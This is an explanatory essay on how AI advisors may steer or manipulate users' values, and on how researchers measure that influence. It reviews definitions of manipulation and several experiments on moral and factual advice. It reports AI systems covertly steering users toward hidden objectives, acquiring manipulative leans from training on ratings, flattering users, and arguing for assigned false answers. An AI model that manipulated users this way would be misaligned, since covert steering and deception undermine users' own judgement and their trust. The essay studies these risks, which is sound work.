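# Risks of value manipulation by AI advisors in dialogue with users

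## AI advisors, values and the meaning of manipulation

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person consults in conversation about what to do or what is right. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) notes that people already use commercial chatbots in this way. Some developers have also built advisors with a fixed outlook, such as a Catholic chatbot that gives advice on faith. Such advice can change what people care about as well as what they decide. An advisor steers a user when it systematically pushes the user's values or conclusions in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it to. Steering becomes value manipulation when it works by means the user has not noticed or would not accept, such as concealment or bypassing the user's reasoning.

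Suppose a user, Ruth, is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She discusses the decision with an AI advisor over several evenings. The advisor may change her beliefs about the facts, for example by telling her that rent in the new city would take up most of the salary increase. It may change her conclusion by persuading her that a six-month trial is better than accepting or declining outright. It may also change how much she values her career relative to a shared life, which would affect later decisions, about children or an ailing parent, on which she never asked for advice. Ruth can check the rents, and she can reconsider her conclusion when the trial ends. A change in her values is harder to review because she would be judging it by the values that had changed.

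### Values and how they change

A value is a general goal, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Value priorities are the relative importance a person gives to different values at a particular time. Ruth may value both achievement and care for others all her life, but put achievement first during a week of appraisals at work and care for others first during a week when her partner is ill.

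Attitudes, preferences and single moral judgements resemble values but are easier to change. An attitude is a judgement about a particular object, such as Ruth's dislike of big cities. A preference ranks options, such as renting over buying. A single moral judgement concerns one act, such as Ruth's view that it would be wrong to accept the job before telling her partner. Any of these can change while her values stay the same. If the advisor convinces Ruth that the new city is safer than she thought, her attitude to it may improve because she still values security. Experimental evidence that people changed a moral judgement is therefore not enough to show that their values changed.

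Psychologists most often describe values using Shalom Schwartz's theory, which Steinert (2023) sets out in detail in *Psychology and Value*. Schwartz treats values as beliefs about which goals are desirable, and these beliefs are tied to emotion. People rank their values by importance and use them, mostly unconsciously, to judge actions and events. Schwartz arranges the basic values in a circle, placing them closer together the easier they are to pursue together, and sorts them into four groups. Conservation, which covers values such as security and tradition that favour order and self-restriction, is opposite openness to change. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, is opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people.

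Researchers have repeatedly confirmed the circle's prediction that when one value becomes more important to someone, neighbouring values tend to become more important too, and opposite values less important. An advisor that discusses promotion and pay with Ruth in the evenings might therefore weaken her concern for her partner without ever mentioning him.

Large changes in values are uncommon, though. *The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) compares values to schemas, the mental frameworks through which people interpret events. People remember what fits a schema, and forget what doesn't or reinterpret it until it does. They also seldom think deeply about their values, so they seldom challenge them.

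Bardi and Goodwin describe two ways that value change can begin. Sometimes a cue in the surroundings activates a value without the person's awareness. In one experiment, American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of "I" or "we", and read a matching story. Those given the "I" version then placed more importance on individualistic values, and those given the "we" version placed more on collectivistic ones. In other cases, people think about a value and revise it deliberately. In a series of experiments, simply asking people to write down reasons for their values changed those values, unless they already had arguments ready.

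Most such changes fade. Bardi and Goodwin argue that a change usually lasts only if the cue or challenge recurs in the same direction, although one occasion that provokes a lot of thought can be enough. The field evidence that Steinert collects fits this fairly well. Finnish students gave more weight to security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only briefly. A study of police recruits, university students and Poles who moved to Britain found lasting change in all three groups, and the most among the migrants, whose surroundings had changed in many ways at once.

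One evening's conversation is therefore more likely to shift Ruth's priorities for a while than to change her values. But an advisor she consults every day could provide the repetition that lasting change seems to need. Open preaching may be less of a worry. Bardi and Goodwin expect people to resist direct persuasion because values are close to their sense of self, and they think most value change happens in other ways.

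### Generic and personalised advisors

Much depends on whose values the advisor starts from. A generic advisor applies a fixed set of values to everyone, such as those of utilitarianism, Stoicism or Calvinism. A personalised advisor tries to help a user live by the user's own values. Lang imagines one that interviews the user, perhaps also reads her digital records, and builds one model of the person she is and another of the person she wishes to become. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between the two. Ordinary chatbots fit neither description well. Lang likens them to freelance writers, with no lasting commitments beyond those that come from training and the developer's standing instructions.

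Lang offers three reasons for preferring personalised advisors. First, generic ones face a bootstrapping problem, because Ruth has no reason to pick the Calvinist advisor over the Stoic unless she already leans towards Calvinism. A personalised advisor can begin from the mixture of values that she, like most people, holds. Second, personalised advice suits hard choices, which depend on particulars. General remarks about autonomy or duty will not help Ruth much, but an advisor that knows her history could remind her that she turned down a similar move five years ago, and why. Third, a personalised advisor can adapt as its user grows, while a generic one can only keep defending the same creed against her.

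The argument from particular choices seems the strongest of these. The argument from neutrality needs care, and Lang calls the neutrality "qualified". A Stoic advisor at least tells Ruth which values it promotes, so she can discount its advice. If an advisor presents its suggestions as following from her own values, she has less reason to discount them and may not notice a mistake in its model of her.

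Lang calls this danger the "interference problem". People tend to grant machines more authority than they deserve, and a user may accept a false claim about herself because the advisor seems to know her better than she does. She may then act on the claim until it becomes true. For example, Ruth takes the job after being told that she is ambitious at heart, and she becomes ambitious as a result. Lang expects the risk to be highest for users who consult their advisor constantly, or who are isolated and impressionable. Lang uses the term "value hijacking" for cases in which the advisor determines the content of a user's values in place of the user's own judgement. As a safeguard, Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which advisor and user must give each other reasons before the advisor changes its picture of the user's values.

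### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. Philosophers have found it harder to say what these tactics have in common than to give examples.

One popular account defines manipulation by concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulators influence people in ways those people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, a view that Klenk (2021) quotes and argues against in *(Online) manipulation*. Concealment distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable alternative. AI researchers still use the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*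 (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives produced short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

Klenk objects that some manipulation happens in plain sight. In one example, a father who fears New York repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with worry if she goes, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, knows exactly why, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether manipulation has occurred depends on how alert the target is. Regulators who accept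 this definition may then prefer teaching the public to be vigilant over restraining manipulators.

Defenders of the concealment view can reply that if a woman knows her father is playing on her guilt and cannot resist, he has coerced her. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, and the decision is still her own. This reply handles the father's case fairly well but not the advertisements, which take no option away from the marketing expert and give her no reason, good or bad, to want a child.

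Other accounts focus on how the influence affects a person's thinking. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) counts an act as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) finds this criterion both too wide and too narrow. It is too wide because people accept most testimony without deliberating about it, and Ruth can take the advisor's word on tax rates without being manipulated. It is too narrow because some manipulators rely on their targets' reasoning. For example, a candidate may use biblical phrases in speeches, counting on religious voters to infer that he is one of their own.

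Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. In the 2021 definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. The manipulator may well believe that good reasons exist, as parents often do when they trick a small child into putting on a coat. Klenk does not define manipulation as wrong, and suspects that parents are often right to act this way.

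In the 2024 paper, Klenk speaks of indifference instead of carelessness and extends the idea to machines. Accounts of manipulation that require an intention to trick someone cannot cover a system that has no intentions. But a system can be indifferent in how it functions. If a recommender system displays a video because it holds attention, and showing viewers their reasons plays no part in the selection, the influence qualifies as indifferent. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* makes the same point about a website whose design serves a function that no individual intended. This definition may cover too much. Klenk concedes that generative AI might count as manipulative by its nature, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

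*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four criteria that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might draw on, and lists the problems with each.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. In Ruth's case the path might be: answer → Ruth's mood → Ruth's rating → reward. A system may never act on such an incentive, so finding the path does not prove manipulation.
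- **Intent.** The system behaves as though it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers have no agreed test for this. Without the criterion, however, a single random lapse would count as manipulation.
- **Covertness.** The person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is unclear which ignorance matters, since users may know nothing of the training process or the decision procedure.
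- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been. That comparison needs a baseline, and people's values change without advisors too, often for the better.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while a person who knows about it and doesn't agree is being coerced. The baby advertisements are also hard to fit into this argument, because the definition of coercion they cite requires reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and the advertisements don't do that.

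### Three versions of Ruth's consultation

The accounts give different verdicts when the advisor favours the job in different ways. In the first version, it argues openly, telling Ruth that she should accept, explaining why, and naming the main consideration against. In the second, it makes no recommendation and says only true things, but it silently favours the job through emphasis, giving four paragraphs to salary and promotion and half a sentence to her partner. In the third, developers trained the advisor on users' ratings, and users rated bold and encouraging answers highly, so the advisor now leans towards the bolder option in thousands of consultations, although nobody intended this.

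| Account | Open argument | Silent emphasis | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if Ruth could not easily notice | Unnoticed, but nobody hid it |
| Bypassing reason | No | Unclear: she deliberates on a skewed selection | Depends on how the push works |
| Careless influence | No, if the advisor argues in order to show reasons | Yes, if the emphasis serves only to move her | Yes, if indifference can be a matter of function |
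| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Covertness absent | Covertness present, the rest unknown | Incentive and covertness present, intent and harm disputed |

A transcript provides little evidence of why the advisor silently emphasized pay. Every answer has to put something first, and an advisor might have written the same four paragraphs because it judged that Ruth most needed to hear about pay. Klenk therefore doubts that software could detect manipulation from wording alone, and suggests working out what the system would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user, then treating a difference from the actual answer as a sign of indifference. The test is sensible but hard to run, since someone must first decide which reasons Ruth has.

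Older definitions of manipulation have the most trouble with cases where training, rather than anyone's intention, pushes a system to manipulate. Such cases are realistic. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from human writing that contains manipulation, and that training on human approval rewards whatever wins approval. For example, an authoritative tone may lead raters to approve wrong answers. Someone can still be responsible for manipulation that nobody intended. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that lawyers could impute intention to a system from its designers, its product or its user, or could consider its foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. Foreseeable effects suit this case best, because a developer who trains on ratings can test whether the system's advice leans one way before releasing it.

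These results support a definition of value manipulation that does not require intention and includes methods the user either would not accept or has not noticed. It covers the trained lean, the silent emphasis and the open guilt trip. It also has a drawback that Klenk finds in all either-or definitions, which is that a remedy for one half may do nothing for the other. For example, a disclaimer exposes a hidden push but does not weaken a guilt trip. Value hijacking can happen without manipulation if Ruth knowingly lets the advisor decide what she cares about.

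### Why some influence has to remain

An advisor with no influence would avoid all these objections, but Lang observes that if nothing it wrote could affect Ruth, it would serve no purpose in her deliberation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more, since its purpose is to change students' beliefs. The practical question is which influence is acceptable, and by whose standard.

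Consent is the obvious candidate. Lang would let users choose how forcefully their advisor engages with them, with a restrained default for those who have no firm view, but admits that a personalised system's effect on a particular person is hard to predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Later approval is weak evidence on its own, because if the advisor has reordered Ruth's priorities, she may well be grateful for the new order.

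Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet a stricter standard than the one people apply to each other. One reason to agree is scale. A friend with a bias towards bold career moves can mislead a handful of people, while an AI advisor with the same bias could mislead far more. Lang is less worried, and expects many separate personalised advisors to carry less risk than one central system. That holds only to the extent that the advisors are separate, and those that run on the same underlying model may all have picked up the same bias from its training, however well each one knows its user.

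## How an advisor's influence is measured

An advisor's influence on a user is the difference between what the user concludes after the dialogue and what the same user would have concluded without it. Suppose Ruth talks with an advisor about a job offer over several evenings, then rates her inclination to accept it at 70 out of 100. If she would have rated it at 60 without those conversations, the advisor has moved her by 10 points.

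Once Ruth has talked to the advisor, no one can find out what she would have concluded alone. Her rating from the week before is a poor substitute, because a bad day at work since then might have changed her mind anyway. Ratings by people who never consulted an advisor are no better, since people who ask for advice about a job offer may already be more tempted by it than people who don't.

Random assignment solves most of this problem. Researchers recruit people who face the same decision and randomly choose who talks to the advisor. Before the dialogue, the advised and unadvised groups differ only by chance, and in large groups these differences tend to be small. The unadvised group's average conclusion therefore estimates what the advised group's average would have been without advice, and the difference between the two averages estimates the advisor's average influence. It doesn't measure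 the influence on Ruth, who may have moved much further than the average, or in the opposite direction.

### Change relative to a control group

Many researchers ask for a rating before the dialogue as well as after it. People's starting points vary widely, and taking them into account makes a small effect easier to detect. The researchers then subtract the change in the control group:

influence = (after − before, advised group) − (after − before, control group)

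In a hypothetical example, the average inclination to accept a job rises from 50 to 62 among people who talk to an advisor, and from 50 to 57 among people who think the offer over alone. The advisor's estimated influence is the difference between the two increases, 12 − 7 = 5 points. Measuring only the advised group would give an estimate of 12 points, more than twice as large.

Another design assigns the advisor's side at random, so that it argues for accepting with half the participants and against accepting with the other half. In another invented example, the first group ends at 66 and the second at 48. The 18-point gap shows how much depends on the side the advisor takes, which is useful to know if the concern is that whoever controls the advisor could push users either way. But the gap doesn't show how much each advisor moved its users. If people without advice end at 57, each advisor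 moved its users by 9 points. If they end at 64, the advisor in favour moved its users by only 2 points and the one against by 16.

### Regression to the mean

Assigning the advisor's side at random also prevents an error that can arise when the side depends on the user's first answer. People's answers vary from day to day, so someone who gives an extreme answer has often done so partly by chance and will tend to give a milder one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

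In an invented example, 900 people rate how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 9. Each person has a settled view, but on any given day is equally likely to give a rating two points below it, equal to it, or two points above it.

| Settled view | People | First answers (100 people each) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 300 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 7 | 300 | 5, 7, 9 |

Three hundred people first answer 7 or 9, with an average of (7 + 7 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7.67. Of these, 100 have a settled view of 5 and 200 have a settled view of 7, so when they are asked again, their average will be about (5 + 7 + 7) ÷ 3 = 6.33. It falls by 1.33 points even though nobody has tried to persuade them. The 300 people who first answered 1 or 3 rise by the same amount, from 2.33 to 3.67.

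If an advisor in this example argues for leniency to users who rated above 5 and for strictness to those who rated below 5, both groups will move 1.33 points in the direction it argued, even if it has no influence at all. To detect this error, researchers have to compare high raters who talked to the advisor with high raters who didn't, because the control group's overall average stays at 5 throughout. If the advised high raters fall by 1.8 points and the others by 1.33, the advisor's influence is about 0.47 points.

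*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued towards the midpoint of a rating scale. In the supplementary analysis, high raters who received no treatment also moved down the scale over the following two weeks, though not within the session. A similar drift among treated participants could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence.

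### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask for numerical estimates, such as the distance between two cities. They then calculate how far a person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance the person could have moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

The weight given to advice is 0 if the person ignored it and 1 if they adopted it completely. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. This person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, which means that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's. Yaniv (2004) also found this in *Receiving Other People's Advice*.

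Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight on advice. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, people can decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. An average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way, or from three who adopt the advice outright and seven who ignore it. These are different problems when the advisor is an AI, because in the second case three people replace their own judgement with the AI's.

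The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, and erratic when the two are close. For example, a person who starts at 60, hears 62 and ends at 64 has a weight of 2. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people use advice, in a way, even when its weight is zero. An advisor that agrees with Ruth may leave her rating unchanged but make her more confident in it. The measure also doesn't subtract any change she would have made anyway, so it needs a control group as much as any other measure does. And it only works when the advisor gives a number, but much of the advice people get about their lives comes as a question or a reminder.

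### Advice from assistants that are always wrong

When a question has only two possible answers, researchers can instead count how often people switch to the advisor's answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) used this measure in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. Its first four answers were all right, half right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

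Some people switch answers without any persuasion, so Jones and colleagues compared the switching rate with a chance rate of (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's initial confidence between 0 and 1. By chance, someone who is certain would never switch, someone entirely unsure would switch half the time, and someone with 20% confidence would switch 40% of the time. This baseline replaces a control group that answers twice without advice, so its accuracy depends on whether confidence predicts switching in this way.

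Jones and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the advisor's answer. Suppose a participant begins 60% confident in answer A and ends 40% confident in answer B, which the advisor argued for. On a scale from −100 (certain of A) to +100 (certain of B), the participant has moved from −60 to +40. They halved that distance, giving a change of 50 points.

The share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer on the fifth question depended heavily on whether they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation:

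| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

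With feedback, people relied less on an assistant that had misled them, although most still followed it when they were unsure. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Participants did recognize some bad arguments. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. But resisting some false answers didn't make them warier of the assistant afterwards.

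Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the supposed answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the dialogue added considerably to the effect of the recommendation alone. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, participants agreed with the AI advisor in 83% of all conversations and with human advisors in 65%. They relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback showed mistakes.

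These rates probably overstate how easily people would give way on a decision of their own. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, most were psychology students, and the questions were about things like whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball. Jones and colleagues also chose questions on which confidence was extreme, which can produce regression to the mean, though this doesn't affect comparisons between randomly assigned groups. The finding about feedback is more worrying for advice on values. Ruth will never be told whether she made the right decision, so if people treat personal advice as these participants treated physics questions, she would have little chance to learn that her advisor was unreliable.

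### Scoring a values questionnaire

Ruth's rating of the job offer can't show whether her values have changed. To measure such changes, researchers often use the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which is based on Schwartz's theory. It contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each of 19 narrow values. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The narrow values combine into the four groups on Schwartz's circle.

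Some people give high ratings to everything. Since value priorities concern relative importance, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's mean rating across all the items. A simplified, invented example, which treats the four groups as equal in size, shows the effect on Ruth's scores:

| | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
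| Before, raw | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Before, mean subtracted | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| After, raw | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| After, mean subtracted | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Ruth has raised only her rating for self-enhancement. Her rating for self-transcendence, or concern for others, is still 5, yet its adjusted score has halved. The adjusted scores always sum to about zero, so when one rises the others must fall. They are useful for studying priorities, but it would be wrong to report that Ruth now cares less about other people. Researchers need to publish the raw scores as well.

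Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, combine the groups into a single score for personal over social focus:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Each multiplier is the number of portraits for that group in a shortened form of the questionnaire. Ruth's score rises from −0.93 to −0.07. Her score is the same with raw or adjusted ratings, because the subtracted mean cancels.

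People who repeat a questionnaire within an hour may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Rahman and colleagues therefore divided the 57 portraits into three forms of 19 and used each form once. They first tested the forms on 100 people, and scores for the four groups of values correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the full questionnaire. Each short form has only one portrait for each of the 19 narrow values, so it can track the four groups but not the individual values.

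### What the control group does

A conclusion reached "without the dialogue" could mean several things, and each type of control group gives the phrase a different meaning.

| Control group | What the comparison isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The whole effect of consulting the advisor | New information, the conversation and extra time spent thinking |
| Fixed AI-written text on the same decision | The live exchange, beyond reading AI-written text | The back-and-forth and the extra time and effort |
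| Unrelated chat with an AI | Discussing the topic, beyond chatting with an AI | The advisor's arguments and the user's own reflection |
| Advice from a human | The difference between AI and human advice | Differences in length, knowledge and style |

Rahman and colleagues gave their control group a fixed text that restated the considerations in a dilemma. Participants who talked to an AI spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that phase, so the extra thinking time may account for some of the difference between the groups. A fixed text can also steer its readers, in which case the comparison will understate the AI's total influence.

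Teng and colleagues' control chats covered topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. These controls rule out the possibility that any friendly exchange with a chatbot changes moral judgements, but they don't show how much participants would have changed by thinking about the moral question on their own for five minutes. Self-reflection may well matter, since Bardi and Goodwin describe experiments in which writing down reasons for values was enough to change them. A control group that wrote about the same question, alone and for the same time, would help separate the advisor's influence from the effect of the user's own reflection.

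### Later answers and conduct

A rating taken straight after the dialogue can't show whether a change lasts or soon fades. Rahman and colleagues measured values again after one further task, and Teng and colleagues asked for new moral ratings after two weeks. The control group has to return as well, because people change over two weeks even without an advisor. Dropouts can also distort the comparison if people who disliked the advice are less likely to return. Short-lived influence still matters if the user makes the decision while it lasts. Ruth could sign a contract on the evening when her career seems most important and regret it the following week.

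What people do after receiving advice is a stricter test of an advisor's influence than how they rate the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them make a binding choice of how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the choice first with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than human advice (d = 0.91), but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

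This result doesn't show that the AI had no influence. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with no advice, the AI could have done anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, and a few participants changed their planned donation by more than £50 after talking to an advisor. The similarity between human and AI advice is more simply explained by the amounts suggested. When advisors suggested an amount, the average was £35.90 for humans and £36.70 for the AI.

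Even so, the experiment is a reason not to measure an advisor's influence by users' opinions of it. Jones and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their first experiment. Participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its next answer.

### Users' writing and real transcripts

An advisor's wording sometimes reappears in what its users write. Because two texts about the same dilemma share some words anyway, Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's text with two sets of AI messages: those the participant received, and those another participant received from the same model about the same dilemma. Suppose Ruth writes a note containing 60 different content words. If 30 of them appear in the messages she received and 26 in the messages the other participant received, the shares are 0.50 and 0.43. The difference, 0.07, is attributed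 to her own conversation.

Some of the wording that Ruth's note shares with the advisor's replies may have come from her. If she mentions her partner's allotment and the advisor repeats the word, her using it in her note doesn't show that the advisor influenced her. Borrowed wording is also weak evidence of changed values, since people can adopt a phrase without adopting the priority it expresses.

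Companies hold records of millions of real conversations, which can show how people behave outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million of these conversations for signs that users were handing over value judgements or decisions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a loose standard, because a rater who always chose "mild" would meet it on every case except the severe ones.

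Transcripts have no control group, and they seldom show what the user valued beforehand. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rate the potential for harm. They count actual harm only when the conversation contains a marker of it, such as the user regretting a message the AI drafted. Many people who regret taking advice will never go back and tell the chatbot, so these counts are probably too low.

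Another approach measures the advice without involving users. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first establishes which side of a question a model picks when forced to choose. Two AI judges then score how strongly the model's replies favour that side, from −4 to +4, without knowing which model wrote them. The experiment asks for each side in turn, so a model that backs its own side regardless will score close to +4 both times. This can expose a bias that users would miss, but it can't show whether anyone followed the advice.

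A model's answers in isolation are even less informative. In Maier and colleagues' study, the AI gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when researchers asked it the donation question directly, but it suggested much smaller donations in conversation.

### From movement to manipulation

All the measures based on users' answers and conduct track how far people changed. Suppose one advisor makes Ruth 10 points more inclined to accept a job by showing her that rents are lower than she thought, and another does so by inventing a rival candidate to hurry her. Both advisors will get the same score. To call the change value manipulation, researchers need evidence that the advisor caused it by means the user had not noticed or would not accept.

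Users' impressions provide little of that evidence. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had received feedback on the always-wrong assistant rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In Maier and colleagues' study, the more strongly participants felt that an advisor had agreed with them, the less manipulative they judged it to be (a correlation of about −0.4). An advisor that flattered its users could therefore easily pass a test based on their impressions.

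Researchers could get better evidence by examining the advisor's instructions and training, and by checking whether its claims were true. They can also explain to users afterwards exactly how the advisor influenced them, and ask weeks later whether they still endorse the change. Because the advisor may have altered the priorities users judge it by, researchers could also ask a control group that it hasn't influenced whether they endorse its methods.

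## When the advisor argues for a conclusion

An advisor that argues for a conclusion recommends an act or a judgement, usually with reasons. Many experiments on such advice use the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save them is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, killing the stranger. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, would push, while deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, would refuse to use a person to stop the trolley.

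### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed only the wording of the question, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Of those who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against. When the researchers credited the advice to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT, the figures were 72% and 17%.

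*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether the arguments were what persuaded people. The researchers used one answer in favour and one against, and made a second version of each that kept the recommendation but removed the reasons. They also varied whether readers believed the advice came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor, which made eight groups. The results cover the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

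| Source and form of the advice | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The reasons made no detectable difference, although readers noticed them and rated advice with them as more plausible. No group went without advice, so the experiment can't measure how far each recommendation moved people. Most people reject pushing when nobody advises them, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect.

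Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a dilemma will take any advice that offers relief from it. They also suspect that people justify their choice afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the moral advisor rated that advisor's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice with reasons), yet they rated the identical text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Perhaps they rated the argument higher to justify following an advisor they respected less. They may also have expected less of a chatbot and so been more impressed by an ordinary argument.

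If recommendations without reasons influence people as much as recommendations with them, requiring an advisor to give reasons won't by itself protect anyone's judgement. This is a difficulty for Lang's co-reasoning, which relies on an exchange of reasons. Ruth could hear the advisor's reasons for taking the job, find them plausible, and still accept its conclusion mainly because she was tired of the question.

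But the finding may not extend far beyond dilemmas of this kind. Each argument about the bridge fits in a sentence, and a reader who sees only "don't push" can easily think of the argument for it. When Jones and colleagues tested physics questions that people were confidently right about, a conversation changed many more answers than a one-line hint did. Reasons probably matter more when someone already holds a firm view, or when the reasons include something they didn't know.

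### AI and human advisors

*What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation (Wolff, 2026), compared AI and human advice in four experiments. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, worked through nine dilemmas. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a human moral expert, and a control group received no advice. The advice for each dilemma was randomly either deontological or utilitarian.

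Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when participants thought it came from an AI and by 78% when they thought it came from a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, either increase raises the probability of that choice from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either source.

The overall influence was modest. Participants agreed with 55% of the AI's recommendations and 54% of the human's. The direction of each recommendation was random, so they would have agreed with about half even if they had ignored the advice. The gap between people advised one way and people advised the other was therefore roughly 10 percentage points, far less than the 43 to 59 points in the bridge experiment.

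The two sets of results also conflict over utilitarian advice, since advice to push the stranger seems to have been very effective in Krügel and colleagues' experiments. Wolff suggests that giving reasons for a utilitarian choice draws attention to the harm it involves. But when Krügel and colleagues added reasons to the advice, support for pushing fell by only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance. Other differences between the experiments seem more likely to explain the conflict. Wolff's advisor worded its suggestions tentatively, and over nine dilemmas it switched at random between defending rules and defending outcomes, which may have led participants to discount it. Krügel and colleagues also excluded everyone who couldn't recall the advice.

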